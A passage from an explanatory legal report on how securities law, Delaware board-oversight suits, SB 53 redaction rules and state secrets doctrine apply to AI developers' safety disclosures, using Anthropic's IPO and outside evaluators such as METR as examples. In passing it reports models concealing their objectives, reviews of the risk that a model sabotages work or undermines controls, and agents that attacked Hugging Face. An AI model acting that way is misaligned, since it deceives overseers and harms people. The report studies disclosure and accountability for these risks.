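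She would also have to show that the sentence was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts consider both how likely a possible event is and how large its effects would be, so even a small chance of an accident that would ruin the company can be material. Human extinction is an odd case because an investor who feared it would gain little by switching to another company's shares. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). He mentioned CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024.

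A plaintiff would therefore do better to rely on the passage about hacked systems than on the one about humanity. Her case is also stronger because Anthropic, as Ortutay reports, wins business customers by emphasising safety. Some of those customers might leave if they learned that the company had been careless, and investors would certainly care about that.

### Opinions and half-truths

Companies often phrase safety claims as opinions, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate." The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful, but the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

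The Court also held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors. A company may be liable if it leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, if a company says it believes its conduct is legal, investors would normally expect it to have asked a lawyer.

The same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of its models evading oversight. If one engineer had spent an afternoon searching a tenth of the logs, the statement would be literally true, but investors would have assumed a much more thorough search. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's search was this limited, and under *Omnicare* a plaintiff must identify particular facts that the company left out, rather than just allege that the search was inadequate.

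Shareholders sometimes complain that a company said nothing at all. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil, and it didn't warn investors that new international limits on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for storage. Its shares fell 41% in 2018 after it disclosed that customers were leaving. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure silence. A half-truth is a statement that leaves out a fact that would change its meaning. The Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

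Suppose a developer's monitoring of its internal agents was off for a month. If the developer tells investors that it monitors its agents but leaves out the month, it may have told a half-truth. It has committed no fraud under Rule 10b-5 if it has never mentioned monitoring. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to say less about safety, though SB 53 doesn't let large developers avoid the subject entirely.

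A company also has less freedom to stay silent in a registration statement. SEC rules require it to discuss the material factors that make the investment risky, and Section 11 makes it liable for leaving out a required fact even if nothing else in the document is about that subject.

### Risks that have already happened

A warning can mislead investors if the company presents a past event as a future possibility. In March 2018, Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its lawyers and policy staff warned executives that disclosing the bug would attract regulators' attention. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Alphabet had listed privacy problems among those risk factors as something that could damage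 its business, but did not mention the Google+ bug there.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October. A lower court dismissed the shareholders' suit, but the federal appeals court for California and other western states revived much of it in *In re Alphabet* (2021). The appeals court held that a warning about what "could" happen may mislead a reasonable investor when the risk has already "come to fruition". Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

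Anthropic avoids this problem in several places. According to ABC News, it tells investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. An investor would find it hard to claim that Anthropic presented those risks as hypothetical.

Other warnings remain conditional. Anthropic says its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also says its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because they have become better at concealing their objectives. If a safety team had told executives in September that it could no longer test the newest model properly, those warnings would look much like Alphabet's. Under Section 11, investors wouldn't need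 to prove that anyone chose the word "may" to deceive them.

Courts elsewhere have been less sympathetic to investors. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states reasoned that a risk warning describes what might go wrong, so a reasonable reader wouldn't infer anything from it about the present. The Supreme Court took up the question in a case against Facebook but dismissed the case in November 2024 without answering the question. Most frontier developers are in California, where federal judges must follow *Alphabet*.

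### Promises about the future

The safe harbour in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* gives companies extra protection when they talk about their plans. It covers forecasts and management's "plans and objectives" for future operations, including plans for products. A company is not liable for such a statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, the plaintiff must prove that an executive actually knew the statement was false.

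The safe harbour does not apply to statements made in connection with an initial public offering unless the SEC has made an exception. The U.S. Code has a matching exclusion for fraud suits under the 1934 act. So Anthropic could not have relied on the safe harbour if it had promised in its prospectus to have outsiders test every model, but it probably can if it makes the same promise in an annual report next year.

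Even in an initial offering, the company can use an older, judge-made defence called "bespeaks caution". Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that it generally requires adequate warnings and no intent to deceive, and that private companies can use it too. Anthropic's long list of risks would help here. But warnings about the future don't excuse a false statement about the present, and a company can't protect itself with a mild warning when it knows of something much worse. In 1996, a New York judge compared this to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch when the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

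Developers can also argue that a safety framework is aspirational, like a corporate code of ethics. Mark Hurd, Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, publicly promoted the company's ethics code. He resigned in 2010 after an investigation found he had violated it by concealing a relationship with a contractor and submitting inaccurate expense reports. Shareholders sued for fraud. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the same appeals court that later decided *Alphabet* ruled against them. It called such a code "inherently aspirational", since a company that publishes one doesn't promise that everyone will follow it. The court also noted that SEC rules require companies to disclose their ethics codes, and it didn't want every breach of a code to become securities fraud.

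A developer could make the same argument about a framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. The argument would work well for goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says its plans are "subject to change", and few investors would read them as a guarantee. The argument would work less well for descriptions of the company's own procedures, such as who tests a model and when. An ethics code mostly tells employees how to behave, and an employee can break it without the company's knowledge. But if a developer publishes a rule against releasing certain models without a test, the company itself decides whether to follow it, and SB 53 obliges it to do so.

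### What investors recovered after earlier disasters

The closest precedents come from companies that reassured investors about safety before or after people died.

Massey Energy told investors that its coal mines had a lower rate of lost-time injuries than the industry average. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that Massey had understated its injury rate and hidden a record of serious safety violations. A federal judge let the case go forward in 2012, and Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, settled it for $265 million. Massey had also said that it put safety first, but the injury rate was a number investors could check.

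The Brazilian mining company Vale made similarly specific claims. It said it followed the "strictest international practices" for dam safety and that 100% of its dams had stability certificates. In January 2019, its dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had obtained the certificate for that dam by deceiving auditors, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023. Vale made some of these claims in sustainability reports, which are voluntary documents for a broad audience, much like an AI developer's risk reports.

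BP's investors had less success suing over what BP said about safety before the Deepwater Horizon accident than over what it said afterwards. BP had told them it was introducing a safety management system across its operations. They alleged that it failed to disclose that the system did not cover contractors' rigs. The Deepwater Horizon, one of those rigs, exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

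A judge let some of those claims proceed, but the investors couldn't bring them as a class action, meaning one suit for everyone affected. They wanted to recover the loss from the explosion itself, arguing that BP had hidden how likely a disaster was. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), an appeals court pointed out that some investors might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, so a single calculation of damages could not fit everyone. AI investors would face the same problem, because many people who bought Anthropic shares after reading about "existential risks" would presumably have accepted somewhat more risk.

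Investors who bought BP shares in the weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion could sue as a class. BP had said that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking, although some of its internal estimates were many times higher. BP paid these investors $175 million in 2016, after it had already paid the SEC $525 million over the same estimates.

The SEC also penalised Boeing for what it said after an accident. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Boeing issued a press release that emphasised possible pilot error and poor maintenance and assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. It had already decided internally that the flight-control software posed a safety issue and needed changing. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis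 Muilenburg, paid $1 million. Neither admitted wrongdoing. The SEC found that they had been negligent. It did not have to prove fraud, because negligence is enough under some provisions that the SEC can enforce and private investors can't.

Both cases show that an incident report is legally riskier for AI developers than a safety framework. Staff write the report quickly, while investors are paying close attention, and it may conflict with the company's own logs.

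### How much could Anthropic's investors recover?

Section 11 damages are the difference between what the buyer paid and what the shares were worth when she sued, or what she sold them for before suing. The formula never counts a purchase price above the offer price. Suppose Anthropic's shares fall by 10%, from $83 to $74.70, after investors learn that the prospectus was misleading, and a suit follows that day. If every share from the offering qualified, the most that investors could recover would be

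980 million × ($83.00 − $74.70) = $8.134 billion.

The actual award would almost certainly be smaller. Investors who had already sold for more than $83 would get nothing, and those who sold for more than $74.70 after suing would get less than $8.30 a share. Anthropic could also reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had another cause. If half the fall came from a general drop in technology shares, the maximum would be about $4.07 billion.

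Section 11 provides no damages if the shares are worth more than the $83 offer price, even if the prospectus was false. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were trading about 45% above that price, or roughly $120. A buyer who paid $120 and watched the price fall to $90 would recover nothing under Section 11. If the price fell to $74.70, she would recover $8.30 a share, although she had lost $45.30. She might recover more in a fraud suit, which can compensate her for the amount the false statement added to the price she paid, but she would have to prove intent.

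Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This gets harder once employees and early investors start selling other shares on the same market. The three-year period for suing over the offering ends in November 2029, even if nobody has discovered the false statement by then.

People injured by an AI system get none of this money unless they own shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. California's framework and risk-summary requirements are a step towards one, but they give the public no comparable right to sue.

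### Suits against the board

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. They normally sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. They must first ask the board to bring the case or show that the directors could not judge that request impartially.

The rules come mainly from Delaware, where many large companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to important problems. Directors are liable if they make no such effort or consciously ignore the system's warnings, but not if they are merely careless. The judge called this kind of claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

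Two later cases made this kind of suit more practical when lives are at stake. In 2015, three people died from listeria in ice cream sold by Blue Bell, a Texas company. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder's suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream. The case settled for $60 million. Boeing's shareholders made the same argument about aircraft safety. In 2021, a judge refused to dismiss their main claims because the board had no safety committee and received no regular safety reports, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million.

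Catastrophic risk is plausibly mission critical for a frontier developer, especially one that tells investors AI could destroy humanity. However, a developer with a serious framework has a good defence against the claim that it had no system for monitoring that risk. Anthropic's board, for example, receives the risk reports and quarterly updates on staff complaints. But if the directors ignored clear warnings in those documents, the documents would prove what they knew.

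Delaware judges are also much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring violations of the law than for taking bad business risks. Before 2026, a board that let managers skip a promised test could have called that a business decision. Under SB 53, if a large developer's board knowingly allows this, it is tolerating a violation of law. The directors could face a claim much larger than the fine, which may be only $1 million.

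Shareholders who plan such a suit have an advantage over those who allege securities fraud. Before they sue, they can ask a Delaware court to order the company to hand over board minutes and similar records, as long as they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Boeing's shareholders built much of their complaint from records they obtained this way.

A recent suit against Alphabet's directors comes closest to testing these rules on an AI developer. A shareholder alleges that the board ignored red flags that Google was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The complaint concerns copyright and biometric privacy, and the alleged harm is a costly "tidal wave of litigation". The shareholder doesn't allege that Google broke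 its Frontier Safety Framework, but another shareholder could make that claim in the same kind of suit.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's public purpose?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

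Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so a modest pension fund or a group of investors could qualify. Customers, neighbours of a data centre and victims of an attack could not sue unless they owned enough shares.

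The shareholders would then have to meet a demanding standard. The directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Suppose the board discusses a dangerous model for two days, hears from its safety staff, and releases it because less careful rivals are about to release theirs. Many people might disagree with that decision, but a court would be unlikely to overturn it. The shareholders would have a better chance if the board had never discussed the danger.

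The same standard protects directors who put safety first. If Anthropic held back a profitable model and its shares fell, an investor could complain that the directors had sacrificed her returns, but the directors could cite the company's purpose in their defense. Directors of an ordinary company have less freedom to put safety ahead of returns. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder with a diversified portfolio argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm its business did to the rest of the economy, and therefore to his other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed the case because the directors' duty was to increase the value of Meta itself.

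Anthropic shareholders who dislike the directors' choices can't easily vote them out either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders' special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic warns investors that this structure may make it hard for them to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will hold directors accountable on safety in the shareholders' place, since he sees it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

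### Northgate sells shares

Suppose Northgate had gone public a month after releasing its model and before the attack on the railway station, selling 100 million shares at $50. It wrote in its prospectus, "Our framework requires outside testing before we release any model above our bioweapons threshold." It also warned that its models "could one day" help people make biological weapons.

Both sentences would create legal risk for Northgate. The first is literally true, because the framework did require outside testing, but Northgate had just released a model above the threshold without that testing. The second presents a test result Northgate already had as a future possibility. Northgate might argue that the framework is aspirational, like Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, but that argument would be weak because investors would naturally read the first sentence as describing how Northgate releases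 models.

After the attack, a newspaper publishes the threshold result and the shares fall to $35. Investors could recover at most $1.5 billion under Section 11. Northgate would try to prove that much of the fall came from the attack, which would have frightened customers away even if the prospectus had been accurate. If it persuaded the court that the attack accounted for $9 of the $15 fall, the maximum would drop to $600 million. The investors would reply that the attack was the danger Northgate had hidden from them.

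A fraud suit would depend on what the executives knew when they approved the prospectus. They might say they left out the result because they believed national security required it. That could explain the omission, but it wouldn't explain why they advertised the testing rule, which they could also have left out.

Whether a suit against the directors would succeed depends on what their own papers show. If they saw the unredacted result and asked whether an outsider had tested the safeguards, and managers lied to them, the suit would probably fail. If they saw the result and knew that nobody outside had tested the model, they knowingly let Northgate violate SB 53. Any damages the directors paid would go to Northgate. The families of the 12 people who died would get nothing from the shareholders' suits, and a large payment to investors could leave Northgate with less money to compensate the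 families.

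## What happens when the key passage is redacted for national security?

A redaction makes it harder to start a suit over a safety plan, but it doesn't necessarily keep the passage from the court. If the company itself decided to remove the passage, a judge can order the company to show it to the plaintiff's lawyers in confidence. If the federal government successfully claims the passage as a state secret, the plaintiff never sees it and may lose the whole case. A reader who finds "redacted for national security" in a risk report often can't tell which applies.

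### Who may redact, and why

SB 53 allows a developer to redact only what is "necessary" to protect national security, public safety, or its own cybersecurity and trade secrets, or to obey another law. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer must also "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

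The company first decides what to redact, and no official has to approve it. But redactions must meet the legal standard of being "necessary", and a company that redacts too much has arguably failed to publish a compliant document, which can bring a fine. A company might have good reason to hide the questions it used to test a model's knowledge of toxins, but that reason doesn't obviously justify hiding that the model crossed a threshold.

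Andrea Martinez notes in the *American University Business Law Review* that developers also hold other companies' secrets under confidentiality agreements. A developer may breach those agreements by redacting too little or break SB 53 by redacting too much. The state's fine is small for such a company, so a developer in doubt will probably redact more. Martinez adds that the right to redact covers only published documents, which presumably means a developer can't redact what it files with the state.

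The public can't get those filings either, because California's public records law exempts them, along with employees' reports of violations. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security.

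Anthropic has voluntary rules for redacting its risk reports. It says it will disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason, though the reason will often be "very high-level". It considers a report "significantly redacted" if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions without the missing information. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding.

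Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted report only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model, a term that refers to automating AI research. If the report covers no such model, Anthropic could black out most of a section on biological weapons without having to get a review. The trust can ask for a review of any report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report, although outsiders reviewed parts of it anyway.

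### What "national security" can mean

Sometimes a company decides for itself that publishing a passage would help an enemy. Even if it is right, courts treat the passage like any other confidential business information. The company can't withhold it from a judge just by citing national security.

In other cases, the government has restricted the information. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A company's test of its own model usually doesn't qualify, but it might if a federal laboratory ran the test or supplied secret questions. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to test what information its models can provide about such weapons. Federal law also makes some nuclear weapons information secret no matter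 who produced it, but no comparable rule covers biological weapons.

A company has to redact classified information, because people who disclose it can go to prison. But export controls mainly limit what foreigners may receive, so a company can normally show controlled technical data to American lawyers and an American judge.

A government contract can also restrict unclassified information. A standard Defense Department clause forbids contractors to release such information about their work without permission, with a few exceptions. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. The word "strictly" suggests that the exception is narrow. If a contract forbids a developer to publish one test result, the developer must still follow the rest of its framework. But a developer could ask for broad secrecy terms, and outsiders might not be able to check whether a conflict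 was real, because the contract may be secret too.

Securities law handles these redactions better. The SEC's Rule 171 requires a company to leave classified information out of its prospectus and to file a statement from a government department that the information is classified or that a decision on its status is pending. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to show that anyone in government agreed with its redaction.

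### Writing a complaint without the missing facts

A redaction hurts the plaintiff most at the start of a case, when they have to allege what the company did without having seen the evidence. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), federal judges have required that the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, not just possible. A plaintiff who argues that the company must have hidden the result because it was bad will struggle, since companies also hide good results that would help their competitors.

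California's state courts are somewhat more forgiving. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), parents and others sued over the advertising of sugary breakfast cereals. The state's supreme court said that a fraud complaint needs less detail when the defendant must already have full information about the facts. A developer with an unredacted report in its files fits that description.

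A plaintiff can also look for evidence outside the redacted passage. If the company sells access to the model, independent researchers can run similar tests on it. The company's conduct may also help, because a developer that applies the safeguards its framework reserves for models above a threshold has probably concluded that its model is, or could be, above that threshold. Neither method works well for a model that the company uses only internally.

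An employee may know what the redacted passage says. Federal trade secret law protects people who give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't allow them to hand over classified information, and a state attorney general's staff may not have clearance to receive it.

The choice of court affects how soon the plaintiff can demand the unredacted passage. California's state courts don't automatically stop discovery while a judge considers a demurrer, although judges often do so in complicated cases. Federal securities law freezes early discovery, so a shareholder can't demand the redacted result until a judge has found her complaint adequate, even though she may need that result to write an adequate complaint.

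The freeze has two exceptions, for specific discovery that a plaintiff needs to preserve evidence or to avoid undue prejudice. In 2002, after the telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed in an accounting scandal, a New York judge used the second exception to give investors documents that the company had already handed to government investigators. Other judges have refused similar requests. If California's attorney general obtained an unredacted risk report, shareholders could ask for the same copy, but a judge might refuse. The company must still preserve relevant documents during the freeze.

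### How a court handles trade secrets

Once discovery begins, trade secrecy can restrict access to a document but rarely blocks it completely. Judges usually issue a protective order, which limits who can see the document and what they can do with it. For very sensitive material, a judge may allow access only to the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts. The experts might have to read it on an offline computer at the office of the company's lawyers.

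California gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege to withhold it, unless doing so would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a tyre failure wanted the formula for the rubber. The appeals court refused because the plaintiffs had shown only that the formula might be useful, not that they needed it. If they had shown a need, the company would have had to explain why a protective order wasn't enough.

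A plaintiff who wants one redacted test result should usually be able to meet that standard. If a framework requires an outside test only for models above a threshold, she can't prove a violation without showing that the model was above it. She would have a harder time getting the full set of test questions or details of how the company trained the model.

If the two sides disagree about whether a passage is a trade secret, the judge can read it privately. This is a useful check on a company that has used secrecy to hide something embarrassing. A judge can understand a sentence such as "the model exceeded the threshold" without technical training and see that a rival would learn little from it.

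The public may eventually see the passage as well. Documents that the parties exchange in discovery can stay confidential, but once a party uses them to argue the case, a California judge can seal them only if an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access, and the sealing must be as narrow as possible. A judge might seal the instructions for getting past a safeguard but let the public read the company's conclusion about the safeguard.

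### When the government claims a state secret

The state secrets privilege is much stronger because even a plaintiff's desperate need for the evidence can't overcome it. Only the federal government can claim it, so a company can't, but the government can do so even in a suit between private parties.

The modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. They asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal although no judge had read the report. Under the ruling, the head of the department concerned must make a formal claim after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. If the danger is clear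 enough, the judge shouldn't insist on reading the document, even in private.

The widows settled. In 2000, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report, which described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005. The episode is a strong reason for judges to read a document before accepting that it is too dangerous to use, but *Reynolds* is still the law.

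If the government's secrecy claim succeeds, the court excludes the evidence. The case then continues unless the plaintiff can't prove it from what remains, the defendant can't present a valid defence, or any trial would risk exposing the secret. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men alleged that a Boeing subsidiary had planned the flights that took them to be tortured in CIA custody or by foreign governments. The government intervened, and the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed the case by six votes to five, so a private company avoided trial because of its client's secrets.

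Secret contracts get even less protection from the courts. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a Civil War spy sued for wages that President Lincoln had allegedly promised him. The Supreme Court refused to hear the claim because the contract's existence was itself a secret. If a developer's contract with an intelligence agency were secret in this way, the developer might be unable to sue for payment, and the agency might be unable to sue the developer for breaking a safety term. *Totten* would rarely apply to contracts that companies announce in press releases.

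*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) concerned a publicly known contract. The Navy had cancelled a stealth aircraft and wanted $1.35 billion back from the builders, who said the government had withheld information they needed to finish the work. They couldn't prove this without revealing stealth secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been when the suit began, so neither could collect. If a federal agency and a developer blamed each other for a failed safeguard, and the evidence was secret, the dispute could end the same way. Because the case was about a contract, people injured by the failure could argue that the decision doesn't apply to them.

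A leak may not help a plaintiff much. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already reported that the prison existed. The Supreme Court still upheld the state secrets privilege because the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation. By the same reasoning, if a newspaper published a classified test result, the government could still try to stop the company's staff from confirming it. The plaintiff could ask an expert to run an unclassified test instead.

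Congress can give judges a way to examine secret evidence, but it has to say so clearly. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), Muslims in southern California alleged that an FBI informant had spied on them because of their religion. A surveillance statute lets judges review certain evidence in private, and the men argued that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court disagreed, but it did not decide whether the lower court had been right to dismiss their claims so early. It therefore remains uncertain how soon the privilege can end a case.

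SB 53 offers even less basis for bypassing the privilege, because it is a state law with no procedure for secret evidence. But a developer's safety plan is very different from a spy's contract, and most claims about an ordinary commercial model should survive. Claims are most at risk where the government helped test the model or uses it for secret work.

### When a redaction misleads

A visible redaction is usually less deceptive than a silent omission because readers know something is missing. But the rest of the text can still make the disclosure a half-truth. Suppose a company reports that its model passed four weapons tests and redacts the result of a fifth, which the model failed. If the company then concludes "our tests support release", readers will assume the fifth result supports release too.

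A company that must keep a fact secret can still leave out reassuring statements that would be misleading without it. In *Berson v. Applied Signal Technology* (2008), a maker of eavesdropping equipment had told investors the value of its backlog of unfinished government work, including work the government had ordered it to stop. The federal appeals court for the western states held that once the company promoted its backlog, it had to avoid misleading investors about what the backlog contained. A company in that position could leave the stopped work out of the total without revealing anything about the equipment. Similarly, an AI developer that can't publish a bad result can leave out any conclusion that readers would reject if they knew the result.

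Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a harder example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was also slightly under two. It suspected this was too high, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. The figure matters because Anthropic may consider its threshold for automated research met if the pace of AI progress doubles.

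The nonprofit evaluator METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A claim that Anthropic misled anyone looks weak on these facts, because the public sentence matched its best estimate. This is so even though a plaintiff could argue that "not yet" sounds like a finding, when Anthropic privately thought the question was close. But outsiders could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had let METR read the private one.

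The stated reason for a redaction can also be false. If a company removes a result because it is embarrassing but cites national security, it has made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 excuses statements that are honest and reasonable, so the state would want staff emails about what to remove.

### Outside reviewers

A company that can't publish a passage can show it to an independent expert, who then tells the public whether it supports the company's conclusions. Anthropic has done this most often. For formal outside reviews of its policy, it says it will withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It also asks the reviewers whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any of them affected a disagreement.

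Outside reviewers who see the unredacted text can find weak arguments in it. METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A plaintiff could cite this to argue that Anthropic's tests alone didn't justify the company's confidence.

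The company's power over the reviewer has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. A reviewer who knows about a veto may still write more cautiously from the start, so readers had to take some of this on trust.

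Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions in October 2026, when it brought METR staff into its offices. METR can publish those conclusions without Anthropic's permission, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives evaluators deep access instead of publishing everything because some safety information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive.

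METR's next major assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can remove without a veto. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Because the motive was competition rather than military secrecy, a court could probably handle the same evidence through a protective order.

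METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A plaintiff could turn that table into a list of documents to request, which makes it much more useful than an unexplained redaction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading the assessment, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A plaintiff could cite her view in a complaint, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because the duties in Anthropic's policy depend on what Anthropic itself concludes.

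Sometimes an evaluator can say that the redacted material hardly matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A reader who trusts METR can then rely on the public text with more confidence.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI chose four groups to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their terms are stricter than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested in September, when he promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger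 project on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules on what Apollo can publish.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
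| Main limit on publishing | Nothing learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may tell readers | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

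The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and the public has no other way to examine models like those. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the committee received a clear warning and did nothing, those findings could later prove what its members knew.

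Critics also object to how little the evaluators can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Internal messages would be especially useful to a court because staff may discuss in them why they skipped a test.

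Evaluators can also help a plaintiff as witnesses. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse someone from obeying a subpoena, although a judge can restrict who hears the answers. A plaintiff whose case reaches discovery could therefore subpoena an evaluator's private report and notes. If companies expect this often, they may share less with evaluators.

None of these groups works for the people a model might injure. They assess risk, but they don't rule on whether a company broke its framework. They also depend on the company's continued cooperation, since no law requires the company to give them access.

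### Regulators who see the original

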